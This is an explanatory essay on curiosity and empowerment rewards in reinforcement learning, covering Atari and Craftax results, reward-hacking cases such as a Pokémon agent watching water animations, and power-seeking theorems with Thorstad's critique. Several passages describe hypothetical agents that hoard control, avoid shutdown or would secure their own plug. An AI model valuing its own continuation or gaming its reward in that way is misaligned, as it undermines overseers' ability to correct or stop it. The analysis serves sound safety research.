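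The dark room is also an old objection to the free-energy principle, a theory in neuroscience on which living things act to minimise their long-term surprise. Its defenders reply that surprise is relative to a model, and that an animal's model includes inborn expectations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the example of an aversion to low blood sugar, and argues that most creatures would find being shut in a dark room highly surprising. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* makes a similar reply to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had revived the objection. This reply works for animals because evolution supplied their expectations, but a robot's expectations have to come from its designer. A mail robot built to expect an empty tray and delivered letters would leave the wall, but the expectation would then be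 serving as a task reward.

### A bad measure or the wrong thing to measure

If the designer wants the robot to explore, watching static is a case of outer misalignment, because the formula measures unpredictability instead of the novelty the designer wanted. A better formula can fix this, and the version of Curiosity-Critic that received the true noise level came close to doing so.

Suppose the mail robot measures novelty perfectly, and the basement holds a million files, each with its own fixed serial number. The robot can learn every number, and each new one is a real gain in information, so it ignores the television and reads serial numbers for months while the letters stay in its tray. This would suit someone who wanted a catalogue of the basement, just as Bhaskara and Wang wanted an accurate model of the grid and rewarded the agent for improving one. But for someone who wants the mail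 delivered, the robot is no more useful than one that watches static, and a better estimate of noise would not change that.

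## What curious agents do in games

A screen showing random images can trap a curious agent, but many video games contain almost nothing random, which makes them good for studying how curious agents behave without that distraction. Games also keep a score, which researchers can hide from an agent during training and then use to measure how well it plays.

### Training without a score

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on the curiosity reward alone in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of *Pong* with a curious player on each side, a juggling task, a walking robot, and a maze with and without a television. The reward was a forward model's prediction error. Agents did badly everywhere when the model predicted raw pixels. They did much better when it predicted either the features that Pathak and colleagues' inverse model learns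 or the output of a network with fixed random weights.

Curious agents with learned features scored higher than random play in 75% of the 48 Atari games, and those with random features did so in 70%. For most of the training period the figures were slightly lower, about 71% and 67%. Random play is a weak baseline, and the agent with learned features failed to beat it in 12 games. In some games, though, the curious agent scored about as well as an agent trained on the score itself.

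The most striking result came from *Super Mario Bros.*, where an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game instead of 128 got through 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Agents trained on the first level also had a head start on the second. On the third, which has a night-time colour scheme, only the agent with learned features kept this advantage.

### Why the team hid the end of the game

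Training software normally signals when a game is over, and the learning algorithm counts no reward after that point. An agent can learn to play well from this signal even if curiosity contributes nothing.

Suppose the curiosity reward is 0.1 at every step, so nothing in the game is more interesting than anything else. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's future rewards add up to 0.1 + 0.099 + … = 10. If death ends the sum, the agent loses all 10 by dying, so it learns to stay alive. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, staying alive means keeping the ball in play, which scores points. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in that game. If the rewards were negative, the agent would try to die as soon as possible.

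The team therefore removed the signal. Death then just takes the agent back to the start, where its future is again worth 10 in this example, so it loses nothing by dying. In the real experiments, the agents still tended to avoid dying because they had seen the start of the game many times and could predict it well.

An agent trained to score points still needs the "game over" signal. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues warn that if the score kept accumulating across games, an agent could find a reward near the start, then repeatedly die on purpose to collect it again. They therefore let the curiosity return continue past "game over" but end the task return there.

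### Why curiosity and game scores often agree

In *Breakout*, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder for the forward model to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore gets the most curiosity reward by hitting bricks and staying alive, and the game happens to give points for the same thing. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent cannot predict the details of a level it has never visited, so curiosity rewards advancing through the levels, which is also the aim of the game.

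Burda and colleagues suggest that this is no accident. Game designers want to keep people interested, so they lead players from one new thing to the next and give points along the way. If so, the agreement between novelty and score comes from how games are designed. It gives little reason to expect the same in a place that nobody designed to be explored, such as an office building, where delivering letters does not make the surroundings more surprising.

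Even in a game, the agreement between the curiosity reward and the score can be temporary. The RND team trained some agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* without its score. In the best setting, four runs out of five reached 6,700 points in their best game, well above the human average of 4,753, and one run found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms. But the agents did not score consistently, because the curiosity reward for useful actions faded. They had to pick up a key to open a door and see what was behind it, and once they had done this often enough to predict the result, they had no reason to do it again. This matters for any job that consists of repeating the same useful task.

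### Where they come apart

Burda and colleagues found that the curious agent scored less than random play in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, and remark that in some environments it seems to minimise the score. They suggest that either the score has little to do with exploration in that game or the agent explores badly, but they do not say which applies to which game. The first explanation may apply to *Ice Hockey*, because the curiosity reward does not penalise conceding a goal. Goals at either end bring the same reward if they are equally hard to predict.

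The mechanism is clearer in *Pong*. As training went on, the curious agent's games got longer while its score levelled off, and the team concluded that it was maximising the number of bounces. OpenAI likewise reports that the agent tried to prolong the game against the built-in opponent rather than win it. Getting the ball past the opponent wins a point, but it also ends the rally and brings back the serve, which the agent can already predict. A long rally keeps producing new combinations of ball and paddle positions. When curious players controlled both sides, the rallies became so long that the Atari emulator broke down, cycling through background colours and no longer responding to the controls.

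In *Bowling*, the curious agent did better than agents trained on a clipped version of the score. OpenAI thinks the scoreboard attracted the curious agent because its flashing after a strike is hard to predict. The clipping makes the comparison less impressive. This common step in Atari training caps every reward at 1, so a strike may count for no more than a single pin. Both kinds of agent were therefore following a proxy for good bowling, and the flashing scoreboard happened to be a better proxy than the clipped score.

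### Montezuma's Revenge

For years researchers treated progress on this one game as a measure of progress in exploration. The first well-known deep learning agent for Atari scored nothing on it. In 2016 a pseudo-count bonus raised the average to about 3,700 points and took the agent through 15 rooms. Two years later, Burda and colleagues added the RND bonus to the game score and tested it on six games with sparse rewards. These are the average scores at the end of training:

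| Game | Same algorithm without a bonus | With RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. In a larger experiment on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent averaged about 10,000 points, and in one long run it found all 24 rooms and finished the first level with 17,500 points.

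These scores are now out of date. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) count the game as solved by Go-Explore, a method that returns to places it has already reached and explores from there. They point out that this works because the game always starts the same way and is mostly deterministic, and argue that such games are no longer suitable for research on exploration.

Once the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often began playing with deadly objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and survive, so they are rare in the agent's past experience and continue to look new. The agent also loses little reward by dying, because it expects no more points and its curiosity return continues after death.

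The agent could still have reached something much more valuable in the last room of the level, which lies behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once, so the agent has to save keys by leaving two easier doors shut. It hardly ever did so, because the bonus for holding on to a key was too small to make up for the immediate points it would lose.

### Bonuses across the whole Atari collection

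Researchers usually set the weight of a bonus by trial and error on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and they often compared agents that differed in much more than the bonus. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer test in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They added each of four bonuses in turn to one strong learning algorithm, Rainbow, and compared the results with Rainbow exploring only by occasional random moves. The bonuses were two kinds of pseudo-count, RND, and Pathak and colleagues' prediction error.

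On *Montezuma's Revenge* the bonuses helped a great deal. RND averaged close to 5,000 points, about the same as both of the older pseudo-counts. On six other games with sparse rewards, no bonus visibly beat occasional random moves, and on *Gravitar* the random moves did clearly better. Over all 60 games, the bonuses raised the score in a few and lowered it by about as much in others, and the gains were not concentrated in the games where exploration is hard. Neither choosing the weights on five other games nor training for five times as long changed this conclusion.

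Some of the effects are large. After 50 million frames, RND cut the score in *Chopper Command* from about 6,400 to 2,100. One of the pseudo-counts nearly quadrupled the score in *Seaquest*, from 4,900 to 19,200, but reduced the score in *Robotank* from 62 to 5. Ali Taïga and colleagues describe the harm as "skewing the reward landscape", meaning that the agent is maximising a sum in which the game score is only one part. It is unclear from the scores alone whether a loss came from the agent preferring novelty to points or from the changing bonus making the points harder to learn.

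In *Venture*, the effect of a curiosity bonus depends heavily on the learning algorithm. In the RND paper, the agent without a bonus scored 0 and the agent with one scored 1,859. After 50 million frames, Rainbow agents scored 1,460 without RND and 1,435 with it. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow makes a bonus redundant because it stores past experience and retrains more often on the parts it has most to learn from. A rare success then has a large effect even if the agent has no special incentive to repeat it.

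The test was a little hard on RND. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, an earlier version of the study, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they used only the bonus and left out other techniques from the RND paper that were critical to RND's final score. But this also supports their main complaint that people had credited the bonus with gains that came partly from elsewhere.

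### Open-ended worlds

Newer tests use games that generate a different world each time, so an agent cannot memorise a route. In *Craftax*, a player gathers materials, makes tools and descends through nine floors of monsters. Matthews and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps and tried three bonuses: RND, Pathak and colleagues' prediction error, and a third that rewards novelty within a single game. None improved the score, and the third significantly lowered it, although agents trained with it were the best at one awkward side task, eating a plant. Matthews and colleagues suspect that the game gives points often enough for ordinary learning, so the bonus only distracts the agent.

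*Craftax*'s scoring may also matter. Most of the score comes from 65 achievements, each of which counts only the first time in a game. The task reward therefore already rewards novelty, but only the kinds the designers thought worth pursuing. Adding a general novelty bonus mostly rewards the agent for other kinds of novelty.

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (June 2026) reports a similar result in *Craftax*. Agents without a bonus reached 9.31% of the maximum score, and agents with RND reached 9.62%. When both also received a small reward for keeping their choices varied, they reached 11.66% and 11.68%. In both comparisons, the difference is smaller than the spread between runs.

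*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with people in *Crafter*, the simpler game on which *Craftax* is based. Adults and children played for up to 20 minutes without being told the aim or shown a score. Some agents trained on an intrinsic reward, for either the variety of states visited or information gain, and others trained on the game's own reward. The intrinsically rewarded agents did worse than adults on all five measures of exploration, and worse than agents trained on the game's reward on most of them. Four of the five measures count the game's achievements, which favours agents trained to collect them. Adults also had the advantage of already knowing what trees and pickaxes are.

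In the same study, human players who gained more information by the researchers' measure did not reliably achieve more. One possible reason, as Lidayan and colleagues point out, is that a player can gain plenty of information by trying every action in every situation, even building a furnace in the middle of a lake, although most actions do nothing.

*RLeXplore* (2024), which introduces a library of intrinsic rewards, however, reports strong results with curiosity bonuses in mazes, locked-door puzzles and other tasks where the agent rarely scores. Together with the Atari and *Craftax* results, this suggests that a bonus helps most when the task reward gives the agent almost nothing to learn from, though even then some learning algorithms may not need one.

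### Which of these cases are specification gaming?

Whether each case counts as specification gaming depends on what the designers intended. The clearest case, from *Pokémon Red*, does involve noise. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe how a developer named Whidden wanted an agent to explore the game world, so he rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from all the screens it had stored. The agent soon left the first room, but then stayed in a part of the starting town where the animations of moving water, flowers and passers-by kept combining into new screens. It was earning reward without serving Whidden's stated aim of exploration. Dharna and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, and it is also specification gaming by the definition used here. Raising the threshold for a new screen solved the problem.

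The *Pong* rallies look similar, but Burda and colleagues did not train that agent to win. They wanted to know what an agent does when curiosity is its only reward, and this one played long rallies. It did what the reward favours, and that reward was the one they meant to study. If a developer had chosen curiosity as a proxy for winning, the same rallies would be specification gaming and the reward would be outer-misaligned.

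In *Bowling*, unlike the usual case, the agent did well at the game, so its behavior wasn't gaming by that standard. But it was drawn back to a flashing scoreboard, which as exploration is a milder form of the failure seen in the agent that watches flowers. A good score can therefore hide a faulty measure of novelty. If the scoreboard had flashed after a gutter ball instead, the same agent might have bowled very badly.

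Classifying *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey* requires knowing why the agent's scores were low. If the agent explored badly, it failed to learn the behaviour its own reward favoured. If it explored well but exploring did not earn points, the case is the same as *Pong*.

The agent that played with skulls also had a task reward, and its designers wanted it to find more rooms and score more points. Unopened rooms would probably have given it more novelty and more points than the skulls did, so an agent trained to the optimum would have kept looking for them. This suggests that the habit is mostly a failure to learn. Better training would not remove the agent's indifference to danger, however, because nothing in the combined reward penalizes dying once the agent expects no more points. That is harmless in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but a mail robot with the same reward could finish its deliveries and then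 risk falling down the stairs in search of novelty.

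## Empowerment: rewarding an agent for its own control

A curious mail robot may risk falling down the stairs because its reward does not depend on whether it keeps working. But a robot rewarded for its influence has a reason to avoid the stairs, because it could influence little with broken wheels. Empowerment is the best-known reward of this kind. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent could affect what it will later sense.

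Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out how it would affect their lives. They also prefer to be rich, healthy and free. Salge and colleagues suggest that all of these preferences are about being prepared. Natural selection gives too little feedback to shape an animal's response to every situation, so evolution may have favoured a general tendency to keep options open. Empowerment measures those options. The same formula applies to money in a bank account, rank in a group of chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium, because it depends only on what an agent can do and sense.

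### The capacity of a channel

Let *A* be a sequence of the agent's next *n* actions, and let *S* be the reading that its sensors give afterwards. The agent's empowerment in its current state is

max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* given *A*).

*H*(*S*) is the entropy of the later reading, which is an observer's uncertainty about it, in bits, before learning what the agent did. *H*(*S* given *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the actions. The difference is the mutual information, the amount an observer learns about the reading from the actions. *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing each action sequence, and the maximum is over all ways of setting these probabilities. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity and use it for the most information that a noisy telephone line can reliably carry. With empowerment, the agent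 sends the message by acting and receives it through its own sensors.

Suppose the mail robot faces a red lamp and a green lamp, each with its own button. If every press lights the matching lamp and the robot chooses each button half the time, *H*(*S*) is 1 bit and *H*(*S* given *A*) is 0, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the lamps light at random whatever the robot does, both terms are 1 bit and its empowerment is 0. If a press lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, its empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

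Empowerment is defined using a maximum because it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it usually does. A robot that always presses the red button conveys no information by doing so, even though it could have pressed the green one. An empowerment-driven agent calculates the empowerment of the states it might enter next and moves towards the highest, rather than choosing its actions with the probabilities that reach the maximum.

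This reward avoids the noisy-television problem. A screen of 200 random pixels has an entropy of 200 bits, and all 200 remain after the observer learns what the robot did, so the difference is zero. But a remote control with 1,000 buttons, each of which always selects its own channel, gives the robot almost 10 bits of empowerment, whatever the channels show.

### Counting reachable squares

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, so *H*(*S* given *A*) is zero and empowerment is the largest possible value of *H*(*S*). This entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by picking one sequence for each outcome and giving those sequences equal probability. Empowerment is then log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

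For example, the mail robot moves on a grid and senses only its own position. It can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put. With *n* = 2, it has 25 possible sequences, but many of them end on the same square.

| Robot's position | Squares it can reach in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against a long wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
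| In a closed cell | 1 | 0 bits |

Suppose that a robot charges overnight in a bay of one square, which has a door onto a large room. With the door open, the robot can reach five squares in two steps, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. If someone shuts and locks the door, its empowerment is 0 bits. If this happens on half of all nights, the robot's average falls to 1.16 bits, and it can restore the average to 2.32 by wedging the door open. It could also take the key. Unlocking the door uses one of its two steps, so it can reach only the bay and the square outside, which gives it 1 bit instead of 0.

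The reward does not mention the person, who matters only because they can reduce the number of squares the robot can reach. The same applies to an off switch. A robot that has been switched off can reach only one outcome, so its empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death and consider the resulting aversion to death a natural feature of the measure. The robot must be able to predict the loss to act on it. If its model of the building leaves out the person, or it plans no more than a minute ahead, it has no reason to touch the door.

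### Computing and approximating it

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon *n*. An agent with 12 actions has about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 steps, far too many to check one by one.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) uses sampling instead. The agent tries 1,000 random action sequences in its model of a deterministic world and estimates its empowerment as the logarithm of the number of different places where they end. This tends to miss outcomes that few sequences produce. If one sequence in 10,000 leads somewhere, 1,000 samples find it about 10% of the time. A ten-press keypad code with four buttons would turn up in about one estimate in a thousand, so the robot would usually treat the office behind the door as out of reach, even with a perfect model of the lock. Salge and colleagues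 see some benefit in this bias, because an agent is less likely to lose access to a place that it can reach by several routes.

Researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate empowerment in a noisy world, where counting outcomes is not enough. The algorithm starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then measures how much each sequence's likely outcomes differ from the average over all sequences, and makes sequences with distinctive outcomes more probable and the others less so. It repeats the measurement and adjustment until the result settles.

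A perfect sensor could read a continuous quantity, such as the angle of a robot arm, to unlimited precision, so without noise an agent's empowerment could be infinite. Rounding the readings makes empowerment finite but introduces errors. For example, if an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2 and the software rounds its position to the nearest whole number, in one step it can reach two different readings from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, although its real options are the same in both places.

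Other methods assume a certain amount of noise. Tobias Jung and colleagues developed one that samples possible outcomes, but it was too slow to run on a robot as it moved. A faster method treats each action's effect as proportional to the action's size and limits the overall strength of the actions. This blurs sudden changes, such as the moment a box comes within reach. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) use neural networks to speed up the calculation further, though they tested this only on a simulated pendulum whose physics they supplied.

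Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, avoid computing the maximum. They train two networks to predict the next sensor reading, one of which also receives the agent's action. The reward is the difference between the two networks' errors. If knowing the action greatly improves the prediction, the agent presumably has a lot of control. This is a looser measure because it depends on the actions the agent actually takes, and its link to empowerment rests on several assumptions that Massari and colleagues list.

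### From mazes to staircases

The earliest experiments used mazes. In a 10-by-10 maze with a horizon of five steps, empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the tightest spots, where the agent could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most open ones, where it could reach 46. Squares with high empowerment also tended to be closer on average to the rest of the maze. The agent could therefore find a central position from local information, although Salge and colleagues note that this cannot hold for every layout.

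More surprisingly, the controller for a pendulum with a motor at its hinge typically swung the pendulum up and held it upright, though nobody had told it to balance. An upright pendulum can fall either way after a slight push, so a weak motor has the most influence there. With some settings and a stronger motor, the pendulum stayed at the bottom instead, because a strong motor can move the pendulum into any state from there without the effort of balancing. The seemingly natural goal of balancing therefore depends on a limit on motor strength that researchers may set for convenience.

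In the 2014 experiments, Salge and colleagues let agents rebuild a world of blocks inspired by the game *Minecraft*. An agent could move, carry one block, place it or destroy it. At each turn it chose the action that led to the state with the highest estimated empowerment over 15 steps, counting only the places it could reach. Three agents with the same controller but different bodies each spent 1,000 turns in a small world half full of earth:

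- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels.
- An agent that could fly cleared the blocks away, because to it they were only obstacles.
- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not get out of a hole once it had dug one.

The third agent's estimate still counted every place it could reach by digging, including places it could never return from. Empowerment in this form gives full credit for options that would leave the agent worse off. The team mentions a proposed variant that counts only places the agent can return from.

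The researchers also calculated how much empowerment each agent would have had in the worlds the others built. The climber and the flyer each built a world that suited its own body better than the other's. The climber's work sometimes gave the flyer more options, but only by accident, because the reward did not include other agents' options.

In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the land. An agent that touched lava could no longer move, but the researchers set no separate penalty for touching it. The agent usually picked up a block, laid it across the stream and crossed to the larger side within 50 turns. It only ever compared the states one step ahead, though an observer might conclude that it had planned to open up the far bank. When the lava spread across the whole world, identical agents found different ways to survive because of the random sampling. The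 researchers show one on an island, one in tunnels and one behind a dam.

These agents had a perfect model of their world from the start. An agent that has to learn its model may need curiosity as well, because empowerment does not directly reward learning. Massari and colleagues tested whether empowerment can still help an agent explore. In grid worlds where the agent scored only at the end, they added their approximate empowerment reward to the task reward and compared the results with those from a curiosity reward. The table gives the average number of time steps, over ten runs, before an agent solved the task reliably. If an agent never did so, its run counted as ten million steps.

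| Task | Task reward only | With approximate empowerment | With curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms to a goal | 6,700,000 | 670,000 | 330,000 |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2,800,000 | 2,700,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Fetch a key to reach a ball | 250,000 | 210,000 | 280,000 |

The approximate reward helped a great deal in the first task and a little in the third. It made no clear difference in the second, where a key opens a door, although a reward for control might be expected to help most there. The reward is only loosely tied to empowerment, so these results are weak evidence about empowerment itself.

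### More than one agent

When several agents share an environment, one agent's control can reduce another's. Salge and colleagues describe work by Philippe Capdepuy in which some situations resembled zero-sum games, where an agent could raise its empowerment only by lowering another's. In others, each agent pursued its own empowerment and all of them ended up with a lot of it.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, produced both results with one device. They joined the tips of two motorised pendulums with an elastic cord and had each motor maximise its influence over its own pendulum's angle. Each agent's calculation treated the other's actions as noise. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to rise and stay upright while the cord held the weaker one down. When the motors were similarly strong, both pendulums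 could rise, but each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent.

The same team simulated a flock of 125 agents that would normally turn to match their neighbours. Without empowerment, the flock soon moved in a single direction and each agent lost most of its influence over its own heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

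Neither experiment rewarded agents for dominating others or for cooperating with them. The outcome depended on how strong the agents were and how they were connected, which is not reassuring when an agent is much stronger than the people around it. The team also tried agents that maximise another agent's empowerment, an idea other researchers have applied to people.

### A wrong measurement or the wrong target

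Some failures of empowerment come from measuring control badly, most obviously through the choice of sensor. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of an empty grid. The agent could push the box, and its actions had the same effects whether or not it could sense the box. Without sensing the box, the agent had the same empowerment on every square, as if the box were not there. When the agent could sense the box, empowerment was highest on the squares near it, because two routes to the same square could leave the box in different places.

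The horizon can be too short or too long. With a one-step horizon, a robot in a small locked room may have the same empowerment as one in an open field, if it isn't next to a wall. If the horizon is so long that the robot can get anywhere from anywhere, every square has the same empowerment, so the reward gives no guidance. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods who had to limit their powers before they could take a meaningful part in human affairs.

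Noise in the robot's model also lowers its estimate of its control. If the robot has never visited a floor, it predicts the results of its actions there poorly, so it tends to avoid that floor, while a curious robot would go straight there. The robot cannot tell from its estimate whether a place is truly random or one it has not yet learned about.

Better sensors, a well-chosen horizon and a more accurate model would reduce these errors, but they would not make the robot deliver letters. Suppose it measures its empowerment perfectly and senses both its own position and the letter's. It stands on open floor with the letter in its tray and has one extra action, dropping the letter. In two steps it can end on any of 13 squares still carrying the letter, or leave the letter in one of five places, which adds nine outcomes for a total of 22, or 4.46 bits. After handing the letter over for good,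 it has only the original 13 outcomes, or 3.70 bits. The robot keeps the letter because delivery would lower its empowerment by 0.76 bits at every later step.

Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a state that someone wants if that state is not highly empowered. They recommend the measure when there is no specific task, or to prepare an agent for a task that someone will choose later. An agent that carries every letter at all times is well prepared for almost any delivery, but does not make one.

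### POWER and instrumental convergence

Safety researchers use a similar notion of control for a different purpose. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a quantity called POWER, which measures how well an agent could do on average over many possible goals. For a state *s*, discount factor γ and a probability distribution over reward functions *R*, it is

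POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over *R* of [*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V**(*s*) is the return from *s* under the best policy for the reward function *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the robot can move to any one of *k* squares and then stay there forever, and each square's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. For each set of rewards, the best policy goes to the square with the highest reward. The highest of *k* such numbers averages *k*/(*k* + 1), which is the robot's POWER.

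| Squares available | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| 13 | 3.70 bits | 0.93 |

Both measures rise with the number of options here, but an extra option can raise empowerment without raising POWER. Ten empty cupboards that the robot's sensors can distinguish add ten outcomes to its empowerment. If, under each goal considered, all ten have equal value, they add no more POWER than one cupboard would. This is because POWER depends on what the options are worth, while empowerment depends on whether the agent can tell them apart. Empowerment can also serve as a reward, whereas Turner and colleagues use POWER to analyse agents that pursue some other reward.

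Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as resources and staying switched on. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Researchers usually worry about agents that seek control as a means to another goal, and that goal limits how much control is worth having. A robot rewarded only for deliveries might take the key to its charging bay, but it would give the key back if that got the letters delivered sooner. An empowerment reward makes control a final goal, so a robot rewarded for empowerment would value the key for its own sake.

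Still, an agent's empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of readings its sensors can distinguish. Once the agent can bring about all of those readings within its horizon, further control does not increase its reward. A robot that senses only its position in one building might reach that limit quickly, but one with cameras and a long horizon probably would not.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

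Turner and colleagues prove that if the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. They also prove that, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is optimal for most reward functions. They define "most" by taking any reward function, rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting the arrangements that favour each choice.

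Suppose the robot can either shut down for good or enter a room with three squares and remain on any one of them. The four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, which allows 24 arrangements. Shutting down is best in the 6 arrangements where it has the reward of 4, and entering the room is best in the other 18.

These results apply to optimal agents in fully observable environments, and neither condition holds in the real world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to any decision rule whose settings can be changed to redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, a rule might take a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and choose A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Five of the six settings then lead to B. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that chooses A at every setting. As one version of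 the original paper notes in a footnote, that paper also assumes that a reward function reasonably describes the trained agent's goals, which is not always true.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems give little support to the fear that AI will disempower humanity. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: power may help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may pursue power, and it may pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but caring about other people and the law could still keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. The theorems show that keeping options open and avoiding shutdown are often optimal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that this extends to gathering resources at others' expense, and Thorstad cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting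 that disempowering people might even close off options.

Another objection concerns how the argument counts options. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it counts sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would value the sheep-counting states about equally because they are so similar. That is a good reply, but it undermines the original argument, which also depends on counting states regardless of their value.

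Thorstad also argues that we learn little about a real agent by rearranging its rewards. Suppose a decent person could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour one of the crimes, yet the person was not close to being a criminal. The values people get from their upbringing are not random, and nor are those an agent gets from training. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), makes the related objection that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who will try to choose good rewards.

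This last criticism is right about what the theorems prove, because counting reward functions cannot give the probability that a particular training process produces a power-seeking agent. But the criticism doesn't show that the probability is low. Specification gaming shows that designers' choices go wrong in systematic ways, and Thorstad's comparison with a decent person assumes that training will instil decent values, which is the point in dispute.

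With an empowerment reward, the designer has chosen control as the goal, so we don't need a theorem about most reward functions to show that a well-trained agent will seek control. Thorstad's third claim also concerns how much control the agent will seek. That remains open and depends on the agent's abilities, sensors and horizon; the agents that built staircases, for example, posed no threat to anyone.

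Dreamland is no paradox for such an agent either. The agent will go in if it can reach more states that its sensors can distinguish there than in the building, much as the mail robot would stay with the remote control. A designer might use this to keep the agent harmlessly occupied. But if someone could still unplug Dreamland, the agent would have a reason to secure the plug before going in.

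## Rewarding an AI for the empowerment of people

A robot that maximises its own empowerment keeps the letter in its tray and guards its plug. Several researchers have proposed applying the same formula to a person instead. The mail robot would then estimate how much a clerk's actions can affect what happens later, and be rewarded for increasing that number. It would have a reason to unlock doors for the clerk, but would have a reason to keep a key only if that helped the clerk.

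Yuqing Du and colleagues trained assistants this way in 2020. Two years later Jacob Cannell made the much bigger claim that an advanced AI that maximised humanity's empowerment would need to know little else about what people value.

### Cannell's argument and Byrnes's objection

Cannell's argument has five steps:

1. Nearly all long-term goals require power first, in forms such as money, health, knowledge and influence. This is instrumental convergence again.
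2. An advanced AI will therefore use some workable estimate of how much power a plan would give it.
3. It will also have a model of other minds, because it has to predict what people do, and it can apply the same estimate to them.
4. A selfish AI and an altruistic one then differ only in whose power they maximise.
5. More power helps people reach their long-term goals, whatever those are. An AI that maximises people's power therefore serves their goals without having to learn them.

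If this is right, an empowerment reward avoids the hard problem of teaching an AI human values, which are complicated and change over time. An AI that learned them slightly wrong might make the error permanent. The reward also gives the AI a strong reason to keep people alive, because dead people have no influence.

However, step 4 does not follow from the first three. An AI could estimate power well, understand people perfectly and use both abilities for an unrelated goal. Its designers would still have to give it the goal of empowering people.

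Cannell traces curiosity, social status and even fun back to empowerment. Byrnes accepts that evolution may have given people these drives because they tended to bring power, but argues that people want to enjoy themselves and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, not for the sake of power. On this view, an AI that maximises people's options would pursue something other than what they want.

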